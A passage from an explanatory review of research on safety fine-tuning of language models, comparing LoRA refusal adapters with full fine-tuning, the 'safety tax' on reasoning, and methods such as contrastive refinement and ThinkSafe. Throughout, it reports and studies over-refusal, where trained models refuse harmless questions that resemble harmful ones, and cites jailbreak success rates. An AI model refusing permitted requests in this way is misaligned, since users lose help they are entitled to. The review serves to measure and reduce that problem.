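The columns of V, called right singular vectors, are perpendicular input directions. The matrix multiplies the input vector's component along each direction by a number from Σ, called the singular value, and outputs the result along the matching column of U. Input directions with large singular values affect the output most.

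Let W₀ be the starting weights and ΔW the change that safety training makes. If V₀ and V_Δ hold their main right singular vectors, the condition for little interference is

V_Δᵀ V₀ ≈ 0

In other words, the main input directions of the change are nearly perpendicular, or orthogonal, to those of the original matrix.

A two-dimensional example shows why this could help. Suppose W₀ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0), so it uses only the first coordinate of its input. The safety change has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), so it uses only the second. Let the input be (4, 0) for a mathematics problem and (4, 1) for a harmful request. W₀ maps both to (8, 0). The safety change adds nothing for the mathematics problem and (0, 3) for the harmful request. If later layers produce a refusal when the second coordinate is 3 or more, the model refuses only the harmful request.

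If the safety change instead has rows (0, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), it responds to both coordinates. It adds (0, 7.5) for the harmful request and (0, 6) for the mathematics problem, so the model refuses both.

To check the account on real models, Mou and colleagues compared the top eight right singular vectors of ΔW with those of W₀. For each matrix, they recorded the largest cosine similarity between a vector from one set and a vector from the other, where 0 means the directions are perpendicular and 1 means they are identical. Even in the matrices with the highest similarity, LoRA usually gave values below 0.1, while full fine-tuning generally gave values above 0.4.

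Two other measurements support the idea that LoRA's effects are selective. LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers, so a small weight change cannot explain its small side effects. In a test on 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts, LoRA refusal SFT altered the models' internal activity less than full fine-tuning did on the harmless prompts and more on the jailbreaks.

### Does orthogonality explain the result?

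The two-dimensional example oversimplifies the problem because W₀ ignores the second coordinate. A trained 4096 by 4096 matrix normally responds at least a little to every direction. A correction perpendicular to its top eight input directions can still overlap with the other 4,088, some of which may matter for mathematics.

Similarities below 0.1 are also close to what chance would produce. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the average overlap between randomly chosen sets of directions. For two sets of eight in 4,096 dimensions, the overlap is 8/4096, or about 0.002. This figure averages squared cosines and is scaled differently from Mou and colleagues' measure. The largest of the 64 cosines between two such sets would be about 0.04 by chance, and taking the highest value across all of a model's matrices would raise that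 further.

LoRA starts close to this random case. The right singular vectors of BA always lie in the span of A's rows, and A is initialised randomly. If training moves A only slightly, the adapter will be nearly orthogonal to the main directions of W₀ whatever the training data contain. Initialisation probably doesn't explain everything, because Mou and colleagues found higher similarities, and greater losses of general ability, for adapters trained on finance and code. But it makes the low similarity for safety data much less surprising, and the high similarity for full fine-tuning needs more explanation.

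A nearly orthogonal direction can still be harmful. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA adds strong singular vectors, which they call "intruder dimensions", that are unlike any in the pretrained matrix. To test whether these cause forgetting, they took a LLaMA2-7B model trained on mathematics and shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. They agree that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, which supports the pattern Mou and colleagues observed, but their results cast doubt on the reason given for it.

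Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety occupies its own set of directions in the weights. They identified the main directions in which safety training had changed five Llama and Qwen models. Then they trained the models on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions. For both kinds of training, this part had more effect than the part along an equal number of random directions, although it was no larger. So the overlap between two weight changes is a poor guide to how much one will affect behaviour produced by the other. When they removed the safety directions from a change learned on mathematics mixed with harmful data, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together.

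Full fine-tuning may have damaged mathematics more than LoRA simply because it was trained further. Mou and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for LoRA. That tenfold difference is normal practice, and Thinking Machines, an AI company, recommends about the same ratio in its *LoRA Primer*. Using the same rate for both would have been a worse comparison. But Mou and colleagues report only one rate for each method, and full fine-tuning reached an ASR of 0.05%, compared with 7.80% for LoRA. An earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate might have reached 7.80% with much less damage to mathematics. The fairest test would train both methods at several rates, save checkpoints, and compare ability at equal ASR.

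The run on mixed data only partly answers this. Full SFT left Qwen with a higher ASR than LoRA did and still lowered its mathematics score by almost ten points. However, three quarters of the training examples were general answers from another dataset, OpenOrca, and these may themselves have lowered the score. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA could cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning at high learning rates, so low rank does not guarantee less forgetting. *Learning Rate Matters* raises a similar concern about modified versions of LoRA, whose reported gains over the original are often based on fixed or narrowly tuned settings.

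The effect of rank does not clearly support the account either. Mou and colleagues found that rank mattered only slightly, with very low ranks doing somewhat more damage to general ability and very high ranks weakening the safety gains. If low rank itself protected the model's abilities, the lowest ranks should have done the least damage. Unsuitable learning rates at some ranks probably don't explain the result, since Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the best learning rate is roughly the same at every rank under LoRA's usual scaling. Rank 1 may still be enough for other models, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman report for reasoning models.

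Developers can also impose orthogonality directly instead of hoping that LoRA provides it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) starts from gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter a loss fastest. The method computes gradients on samples of general tasks and collects their main directions as the columns of a matrix M. From each safety gradient g it then subtracts the part that lies along those directions:

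g′ = g − MMᵀg

If the gradient of a general task lies within M, a small step along g′ leaves the loss on that task unchanged, apart from effects that shrink with the square of the step size. This connects orthogonality to measured performance on general tasks, whereas the singular vectors of W₀ show only which inputs the matrix amplifies. This result holds only for the sampled tasks and for small steps, so the method recomputes M at intervals.

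### Contrastive refinement and over-refusal

A safety adapter could leave a model's mathematical ability unchanged and still make it refuse harmless questions. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined why in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They repeated Bianchi and colleagues' method on newer base models, using rank-8 adapters, 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers from GPT-4o. As training continued, the models refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that resembled them, such as a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

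Their explanation concerns how training on one request affects the answer to another. Let s(x) be the score that the model gives to a refusal as its opening token for request x, and ∇s(x) the gradient of that score. A training step with learning rate η that makes the model more likely to refuse x changes the score for another request x′ by approximately

η ∇s(x′) · ∇s(x)

For example, the product of the two gradients might be 1 when x′ is the harmful request itself, 0.9 for a harmless lookalike and 0.1 for a question about hurricanes. Each step would then push the lookalike towards refusal 90% as strongly as the harmful request, and the hurricane question 10% as strongly. Lu and colleagues estimated a version of this quantity that covers several possible tokens. It was high between harmful requests and lookalikes, and ordinary refusal SFT barely changed it. Longer training therefore makes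 the model refuse both kinds of request more often without teaching it to distinguish them.

Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a short stage before safety training. The researchers used 250 harmless lookalikes from XSTest and 500 harmful requests to train the model to make its internal activity similar for requests of the same kind and different for harmless and harmful ones. They applied this training at a middle layer and froze all the later ones. They then trained the usual LoRA adapter on instructions and refusals. The table shows results without and with the extra stage. OR-Bench is another collection of harmless lookalikes.

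| Starting model | Safe answers to harmful requests | XSTest lookalikes answered | OR-Bench lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 81% | 73% → 98% | 72% → 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% → 94% | 66% → 93% | 34% → 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 93% → 91% | 79% → 93% | 59% → 85% |

The XSTest figures are weak evidence because the models had seen those prompts in the contrastive stage. The OR-Bench results are more convincing, although another table in the paper gives 93% instead of 83% for the smallest model in what appears to be the same setting. Lu and colleagues also tried adding the XSTest prompts to ordinary safety training. The share of OR-Bench requests answered then rose to only 53% for the larger Qwen model and stayed at 59% for Llama. The contrastive stage therefore contributed more than the extra examples alone.

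Lu and colleagues also try to prove that separating internal activity must reduce the gradient similarity. The proof doesn't establish the upper limit it claims, because one step replaces the product of two lengths with an inner product, which can be smaller. Their measurements support the claim better, since the similarity between harmful requests and lookalikes fell substantially after the contrastive stage.

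However, the contrastive stage lowered Llama's accuracy from 56% to 51% on a set of difficult science questions and from 45% to 39% on OpenBookQA, another science test. In comparisons scored by a language model, its general answers beat those of the version without this stage only 46% of the time. The contrastive stage also updates the model's own weights up to the chosen layer, so removing the LoRA adapter afterwards does not restore the original base model. Developers who want to return to the original must keep a separate copy. Lu and colleagues suggest that the contrastive stage could use LoRA too, but they leave this for future work.

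## Refusal adapters on reasoning models

Training an instruction-tuned model to reason at length tends to weaken its refusals, so developers often follow it with another round of safety training, which can damage the model's reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage on three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built from the same instruction-tuned Qwen model.

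The researchers ran refusal SFT with full fine-tuning for five epochs on 1,000 examples, comparing their DirectRefusal dataset with SafeChain. In DirectRefusal, every harmful request has the same one-line reasoning trace, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain examples have long traces in which a larger DeepSeek model considers why someone might be asking and what harm could follow before it declines.

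The ability tests were MATH-500, AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition) and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). For harm, the researchers gave each model 1,000 BeaverTails questions and counted the answers that BeaverTails' own classifier labelled harmful. The results for one of the three, s1.1-32B, were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
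|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues named this loss the safety tax, a variant of the older "alignment tax", which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces to work from 2021. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition. If J(θ₀) is the reasoning score of the starting model and J(θ) its score after safety training, then

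safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ)

whenever the score has fallen, and there is no tax otherwise. Averaged over the three tests, the tax was 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 for SafeChain.

In the other two models, a larger loss of reasoning accuracy did not come with a larger gain in safety. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost one point on GPQA after fine-tuning on SafeChain, while its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost eight points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable, but they tried only full fine-tuning at one learning rate, and they note that reinforcement learning might give different results.

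### What the lost points consist of

After DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B solved 49% of MATH-500 problems, while the Qwen model had solved about 65% before any reasoning training. Undoing the reasoning training therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The model may also have refused some of the problems, as Llama probably did on MMLU in the previous section, or answered them without working them out.

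Xue and Mirzasoleiman provide some direct evidence of refusals. When they repeated the full fine-tuning on smaller models, the resulting models often refused programming problems. The standard test code had hidden this by starting every answer with a line announcing a Python solution, which pushed the model into writing code. The same line made unmodified reasoning models skip their reasoning and score too low. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the line, and they suspect it explains why SafeChain reported that safety training could improve a model's programming.

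Some of the DirectRefusal requests are also very mild. One reads, in full, "Say something bad". To illustrate the effect of training, Huang and colleagues asked for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, a question they class as harmful. The original s1.1-32B reasoned for several hundred words and found it. After SafeChain, the model still tried to answer but wrongly concluded that no such word existed. After DirectRefusal, it declined at once. Many people would call this an over-refusal.

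### The same refusals with LoRA

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether LoRA avoids the safety tax. They trained three reasoning models on the DirectRefusal data: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen at 7 and 14 billion weights, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama at 8 billion. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and LoRA for ten. The standard adapter had rank 1 and an α of 16, and it modified only the MLP layers, which transform each token's vector separately after attention has combined information across tokens.

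They scored the checkpoint from every epoch. To test safety, they had each model answer 310 StrongREJECT requests with greedy decoding and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. They define the safety score as the share of answers judged harmful, but higher scores mean safer models in their plots, so the plotted figure must be the share judged safe. To test ability, they sampled eight answers to each problem in AIME 2024, GPQA and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP.

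Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but much less accurate. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their accuracy close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on the programming tests, and the Llama model did slightly worse on AIME. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly across the tests. Safety scores on BeaverTails followed the same pattern.

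This experiment scored every epoch, so readers can compare LoRA with an early checkpoint of full fine-tuning as well as with the last. That makes it a better comparison than the one by Mou and colleagues in the previous section. But both methods used a learning rate of 0.00005, which is fifty times the rate Mou and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, and LoRA normally needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning does. The experiment therefore shows that LoRA can avoid the tax, but full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have avoided much of it too.

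### How small the adapter can be

Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared adapters by the Pareto frontier of each one's ten checkpoints on safety and accuracy. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose three checkpoints have safety and accuracy scores of (90, 60), (95, 58) and (93, 55). The third is off the frontier because the second beats it on both. The first two are on it because choosing between them means giving up some safety or accuracy.

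They ran all the comparisons on the 14-billion-weight model:

| Choice | Options compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 and higher ranks | Rank 1 best on AIME, best or nearly best on GPQA |
| Part of each layer | MLP alone, or MLP and attention | Similar |
| Matrix within the MLP | Up, gate or down projection | Up best; down noticeably worse |
| Layers, out of 48 | 5–20, 17–32 or 25–40 | 17–32 best |

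An adapter on the up projections alone did as well as one on the whole MLP, and better on the programming tests. Restricting it further to layers 17–32 did not lower AIME or GPQA scores and lowered programming scores only a little. The smallest successful adapter therefore consisted of 16 rank-1 corrections, one per layer.

These results are stronger evidence that rank 1 is enough than that it is best. AIME has only 30 problems, and with eight attempts at each, sampling randomness alone can give a score a standard error of up to 3 points. A frontier is also made up of the checkpoints that did best on the test questions, so it favours lucky ones. The three groups of layers overlap so much that only layers 21–24 are unique to the middle group. Comparing the groups shows that the choice of layers matters, but not precisely which layers are important.

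### Stable rank and the refusal direction

To check whether full fine-tuning changes more than refusal requires, Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the stable rank of the weight change. For a matrix M with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, it is

stable rank(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Ordinary rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, while stable rank gives little weight to small ones. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and ten of 1 has rank 11 but a stable rank of (100 + 10)/100 = 1.1. If all eleven were equal, the stable rank would be 11. In the 14-billion-weight model, the changes made by full fine-tuning had stable ranks of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers, whereas a rank-1 adapter always has a stable rank of 1.

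Refusal appears to be much simpler. Removing activity along the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found makes a chat model comply with harmful requests, and adding activity along that direction makes it refuse even harmless ones. A rank-1 correction could work similarly, with its row measuring how harmful a request looks and its column pushing the model towards refusal in proportion. The success of the middle layers is consistent with this, since earlier studies found that directions related to harmfulness and refusal are clearest there.

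The result for the different MLP matrices fits less well. In these models, the MLP turns an input x into

W_down( g(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x )

where g is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A rank-1 correction to W_down always adds the same direction to the layer's output, in varying amounts, which is the closest equivalent to adding a refusal direction. A rank-1 correction to W_up passes through the gate, which rescales each entry differently for each input, so its effect on the output can point in many directions. If refusal needed only one fixed direction, the down projection should have been a good place for the adapter, yet it did noticeably worse than the up projection. Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave the reason open.

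They also tested the orthogonality account from the previous section. Removing the part of the LoRA change that overlapped with the main directions of the original weights produced only modest and inconsistent gains.

### Why extra rank might cost little

Xue and Mirzasoleiman model mathematically when LoRA should preserve an old ability. They replace the language model with a single matrix that already performs an old task perfectly, and train it on a new task whose inputs lie in perpendicular directions, apart from a little noise in the old task's directions. The correct response to this noise is zero. If full fine-tuning runs until the loss stops falling, the matrix learns the new task and then its response to the noise falls to zero, which erases the old task completely.

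An adapter of rank r cannot do this. Suppose the new task needs rank q. Once the adapter has used q directions to learn it, r − q are left over, and the best remaining way to lower the loss is to cancel the strongest directions of the old task. Cancelling a direction with singular value σᵢ destroys an amount σᵢ² out of a total of σ₁² + σ₂² + …. No direction costs more than σ₁², so, apart from terms that vanish as the noise shrinks,

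share of the old task lost ≤ (r − q) / (stable rank of the old task)

A surplus direction destroys at most 0.8% of the old task when the stable rank is 118.5, one of the values used in the simulations, but could destroy 83% when the stable rank is 1.2. An adapter whose rank is somewhat too high should do little damage if reasoning is spread over many directions and refusal needs few.

The model's prediction of complete forgetting under full fine-tuning depends heavily on training until the loss stops falling. When the noise is much weaker than the signal, gradient descent learns the new task quickly and erases the old one slowly, so stopping early would preserve both tasks. Five epochs on a thousand examples may be far too little training for the model to predict complete forgetting.

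Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that following instructions probably occupies fewer directions than reasoning does, so LoRA should protect it less well. The evidence for this is mixed. When they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse, LoRA did not give a good balance between safety and scores on three language-understanding tests. But Mou and colleagues got good results with LoRA on larger instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, where most general scores barely moved. The small size of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's model could explain their result equally well, and they did not measure how many directions its abilities occupy.

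### Refusing harmless requests

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's accuracy scores suggest that a rank-1 adapter rarely makes a model refuse ordinary mathematics or programming problems, but they don't show whether it makes the model refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, provide the missing test. Their main subject is a method in which a model writes its own refusals, but they also trained models on direct refusals for comparison. They measured over-refusal on the 250 harmless XSTest questions, using the guard model WildGuard to identify refusals, and Llama Guard 3 to judge answers to harmful requests. The reasoning score is the average of AIME 2024, GPQA, MATH-500 and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell gives the figure before and after training:

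| Starting model | StrongREJECT ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66.5% → 11.8% | 52.8% → 36.3% | 5.2% → 83.6% | 45.0% → 40.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.1% → 5.8% | 51.1% → 35.8% | 1.2% → 61.6% | 64.9% → 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.3% → 3.2% | 43.0% → 36.2% | 0.8% → 32.0% | 74.5% → 74.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 1.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 0.4% → 37.6% | 76.1% → 78.0% |
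| Qwen3-14B | 3.2% → 0.6% | 35.1% → 23.2% | 1.6% → 35.2% | 82.6% → 81.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 0.3% | 36.5% → 21.1% | 1.6% → 39.2% | 82.7% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 82.1% → 82.8% | 51.6% → 50.5% | 0.0% → 8.4% | 53.8% → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 63.6% → 33.6% | 53.2% → 50.2% | 1.2% → 43.6% | 69.2% → 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 54.0% → 0.6% | 49.7% → 32.6% | 0.4% → 50.0% | 67.7% → 62.9% |

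For most of these models, the reasoning score fell by less than two points. On StrongREJECT, Qwen3-8B gave only eight fewer harmful answers out of 313 after training, while the number of harmless questions it refused rose from 1 to 94 out of 250. A researcher who measured only reasoning and StrongREJECT would miss this side effect. The model still answered more than a quarter of the WildJailbreak prompts harmfully. The training seems to have taught it to refuse requests that sound dangerous, so it refuses many harmless requests and answers many disguised harmful ones.

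How much this counts against Xue and Mirzasoleiman depends on how similar the training was, which is not entirely clear from the description. Lee and colleagues state that they used LoRA for every configuration, but also that they kept each comparison method's original settings, and Huang and colleagues had used full fine-tuning. Most likely they kept Huang and colleagues' five epochs and 1,000 examples but used LoRA, because they list full fine-tuning among the things they did not test. The small losses in reasoning also suggest LoRA, since Qwen3-32B lost 0.3 points, whereas another 32-billion-weight model had lost 30.9 after full fine-tuning.

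Even on that reading, the adapters differed. Lee and colleagues used rank 32 with an α of 16 on two attention matrices, and report a base learning rate of 0.00001. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used rank 1 on the MLP, with a learning rate five times as high. The harmful requests may differ too, since Lee and colleagues cite WildJailbreak as their source, while Huang and colleagues took theirs from a BeaverTails collection. A rank-1 MLP adapter might therefore cause less over-refusal.

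However, there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear. DirectRefusal contains no harmless requests, so nothing in the training penalises a model for refusing one. Lu and colleagues described refusals spilling over from harmful requests to harmless lookalikes, which could happen at any rank. Using a single measured direction could even make the problem worse if lookalikes score almost as high along it as harmful requests do.

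The fixed one-line trace may contribute more to over-refusal than LoRA does. Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B for five epochs on STAR-1, which has 1,000 examples, as DirectRefusal does, but whose traces reason through safety policies before answering. The model's ASR on HarmBench was 24.4%, the same as after DirectRefusal, but it refused only 6.8% of the harmless XSTest questions instead of 37.6%. The two datasets also contain different requests, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

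## ThinkSafe and refusals the model writes itself

Training on a fixed one-line refusal made Qwen3-8B decline more than a third of the harmless questions in XSTest. Lee and colleagues propose ThinkSafe, which replaces that line with reasoning and refusals that the model writes itself, then trains a LoRA adapter on them. They tested it on nine reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights.

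### How the model writes its training data

The prompts come from SafeChain, a dataset of about 40,000 harmful and harmless requests. A frozen copy of the starting model answers each prompt once. In a step called refusal steering, ThinkSafe inserts an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Harmless prompts get no instruction. The dataset already labels which prompts are harmful, so the model doesn't have to identify them.

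The researchers then run Llama Guard 3 on every answer and discard those it labels unsafe. They pair the remaining answers with the original prompts, leaving out the instruction, and train the model on these pairs for three epochs with the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The harmless examples keep their full reasoning traces, so the model also trains on reasoning and helpful answers.

The guard model rejects few answers, so even the smallest models can usually refuse when told to. It rejected 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's answers to harmful prompts and 4.84% of Qwen3-0.6B's. The highest rejection rate was 12.86%, for the 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1-Distill model.

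In most earlier datasets of this kind, a stronger model, called a teacher, wrote the answers. SafeChain's teacher was DeepSeek-R1, which is many times larger than any model in these experiments. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, also used a teacher and selected their 1,000 examples using scores from GPT-4o. They report that training on these examples improved safety by 40% on average across four benchmarks and reduced reasoning ability by 1.1% across five tasks.

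### The KL argument

A teacher's answers can change a model in ways unrelated to safety, such as how it lays out its reasoning. Lee and colleagues measure the size of the change that the training answers ask for with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) is the probability of that answer in the training data, then

KL(r‖p) = Σ_y r(y) ln( r(y) / p(y) )

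The divergence is zero when r and p are identical. It grows as r favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a harmful request. It complies with probability 0.6, refuses and gives its reasons with probability 0.3, and refuses in one line with probability 0.1. A filter removes the first answer. Rescaled to sum to 1, the other two have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence from the starting model is

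0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.92

A teacher might prefer the one-line refusal and give the two safe answers with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Its answers are equally safe, but they lie further from what the model would have written:

0.25 ln(0.25/0.3) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.1) = 1.47

The general result is short. Let α be the share of the starting model's answers that pass the filter, and p⁺ the model's own distribution after filtering. For any r that contains only passing answers,

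KL(r‖p) = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺)

The first term is how far the model must move from its starting point to stop giving unsafe answers, and it is the same whoever writes the replacements. In the example, α is 0.4 and this term is 0.92. The second term is the additional distance, which is 0.55 for the teacher and zero only when r equals p⁺. The model's own filtered answers are therefore the safe target closest to the starting model.

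ThinkSafe does not quite use this target. A model that nearly always complies would produce too few safe answers to train on, which is why the researchers add the instruction, but the instruction can also change which safe answers the model prefers. Here are two invented ways in which it might act on the same model:

| Source of the answers | Complies | Refuses with reasons | Refuses in one line | KL divergence after filtering |
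|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without instruction | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| Model with instruction, case A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Model with instruction, case B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1.87 |

In both cases, 90% of the answers pass the filter. In case A, the instruction multiplies the probabilities of the two refusals by similar factors, 2 and 3, and adds almost nothing to the divergence. In case B, it multiplies one probability by 0.3 and the other by 8.1, and the resulting answers are further from the starting model than the teacher's answers were.

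The theorem in the paper compares the two methods on average. Let λ be the share of prompts that are harmful, G_h and G_b the teacher's average excess on harmful and harmless prompts, and H the average excess that the instruction causes. Then

teacher's divergence − ThinkSafe's divergence = (1 − λ)G_b + λ(G_h − H)

ThinkSafe has no excess on harmless prompts, because the model answers them without an instruction. It stays closer to the starting model overall unless the instruction badly distorts the refusals. If half the prompts were harmful and all of those were like case B, H would be 0.95 and G_h would be 0.55. ThinkSafe would still stay closer to the starting model as long as the teacher's excess on harmless prompts was above 0.40.

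Whether this condition holds for real models has to be measured, and Lee and colleagues do not estimate G_b, G_h or H. They instead report perplexity under the frozen starting model. For Qwen3-1.7B it was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's, so the model's own answers were far more predictable to it. That fits the argument, but perplexity depends on the variety of the answers as well as on the divergence, and near-identical refusals would also have low perplexity. The models also wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.6, which favours probable tokens, so even the harmless answers come from a somewhat narrower distribution than the theorem assumes.

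The theorem concerns only the training data. As Lee and colleagues note, it doesn't establish that a model trained on closer data will reason better, so evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

### Results

The table shows two of the nine models, scored as in the previous section, with HarmBench added.

| Model and training data | HarmBench ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Reasoning score |
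|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, starting model | 35.05% | 4.47% | 38.35% | 0.4% | 76.08% |
| SafeChain | 41.20% | 38.95% | 36.42% | 1.2% | 78.68% |
| STAR-1 | 24.42% | 1.28% | 29.25% | 6.8% | 78.59% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.14% | 0.32% | 7.35% | 1.2% | 78.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, starting model | 52.33% | 53.99% | 49.70% | 0.4% | 67.68% |
| SafeChain | 44.52% | 46.33% | 42.45% | 1.6% | 64.07% |
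| STAR-1 | 21.26% | 3.51% | 17.60% | 12.0% | 64.51% |
| ThinkSafe | 27.08% | 26.52% | 21.15% | 1.6% | 67.57% |

On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe cut harmful answers on HarmBench by about three quarters and hardly increased over-refusal. Across all nine models, HarmBench ASR fell by 14 to 29 points, and none refused more than 6.4% of the harmless XSTest questions. Changes in reasoning score ranged from −1.0 to +3.5 points.

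The gains in reasoning deserve less weight than the absence of large losses. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from its GPQA score, which rose from 50.7% to 59.7%, while AIME and MATH-500 each fell by about a point. Every other method that Lee and colleagues tried on this model also raised GPQA by at least seven points, including training on the fixed one-line refusals. The starting model's score may have been low because of a problem that any further training would fix, such as the format of its answers.

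STAR-1 was the safer choice for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, especially on StrongREJECT, but it also made the model refuse 12% of the harmless questions and lowered its reasoning score by three points.

SafeChain is the most direct comparison between a teacher's answers and the model's own, because ThinkSafe uses the same prompts and number of epochs. SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's ASR on StrongREJECT from 4.47% to 38.95%. Qwen3-8B already refused almost all of these plain requests, and a teacher more willing to engage with them could have taught it to do the same. But SafeChain's teacher was not instructed to refuse, so the two methods differ in both who wrote the answers and whether the writer was told to refuse.

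The comparison with STAR-1 has a different weakness. Lee and colleagues kept each dataset at its original size, so training used about 120,000 examples over three epochs of ThinkSafe and 5,000 over five epochs of STAR-1, counting repeats. The amount of data matters. SafePath, a method that trains the model to open its reasoning with a sentence about safety, normally uses 400 examples. With ThinkSafe's full set of prompts, Qwen3-8B's ASR on HarmBench after SafePath training fell from 35.22% to 21.76%, which was still much higher than ThinkSafe's 9.14%.

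### Which parts of the method matter

Lee and colleagues gave other models the same instruction to refuse and used them as teachers, to separate the effect of who writes the answers from the effect of the instruction. They summarise safety as the average of the three ASRs and the XSTest refusal rate, so lower is better. The 1.5-billion-weight DeepSeek model improved by 14.3 points when it trained on answers from Qwen3-1.7B and by 8.0 when it trained on its own, but training on Qwen's answers hurt its reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after it trained on the DeepSeek model's answers. A larger pair of models from the same two families showed a similar pattern.

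Self-generated data therefore helps mainly with reasoning. A model that refuses badly may learn more about safety from another model's refusals, even if that model is about the same size, but become worse at other tasks. This is consistent with the KL argument, which is about staying close to the starting model and doesn't address how good that model's refusals are.

ThinkSafe did not improve safety without the steering instruction. Qwen3-8B's safety average, where lower is safer, was 19.6% before training, 4.5% after ThinkSafe and 21.3% after training on unsteered answers. This test overstates the importance of steering because it used SafeChain's stricter filtering rule. The model answered each prompt five times, and the researchers kept the prompt only if all five answers were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing this filter,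 while one that it answers safely 40% of the time has a 1% chance (0.4⁵). The training set therefore excluded almost every prompt that the model often answered unsafely. A fairer comparison would sample answers to each prompt until one was safe, which would also produce the target that the KL argument supports.

The reasoning before a refusal also mattered. When Lee and colleagues deleted the reasoning traces from the refusals but kept them in the harmless examples, the safety average of the 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model (lower is safer) rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and Qwen3-4B's reasoning score dropped from 77.2% to 57.8%. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilises the model's reasoning. Qwen3-0.6B was slightly safer without the traces (27.0% against 29.6%), but its reasoning score still fell by two points.

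Placing the instruction after the prompt worked about as well as placing it before, but the wording mattered. Simply telling the model to refuse produced safer models than asking it to evaluate the risks or examine the harmful intent. These tests used only Qwen3-0.6B, which may be too small to carry out the more complicated instructions, so larger models could respond differently.

### Correcting the model while it writes

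ThinkSafe generates its training answers once, before training. As the adapter changes the model, those answers become less like what the model would now write. Online methods avoid this by sampling new answers throughout training, which takes considerably more time.

GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers to each prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more probable. In this experiment there were eight answers per prompt, and the score combined Llama Guard's confidence that an answer was safe with a check on its format. On-policy self-distillation gives more detailed feedback. The model in training writes an answer y to a request x, and a frozen copy that also sees the instruction s supplies its own next-token probabilities at every position. Training reduces

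Σₜ KL( p_θ(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | s, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

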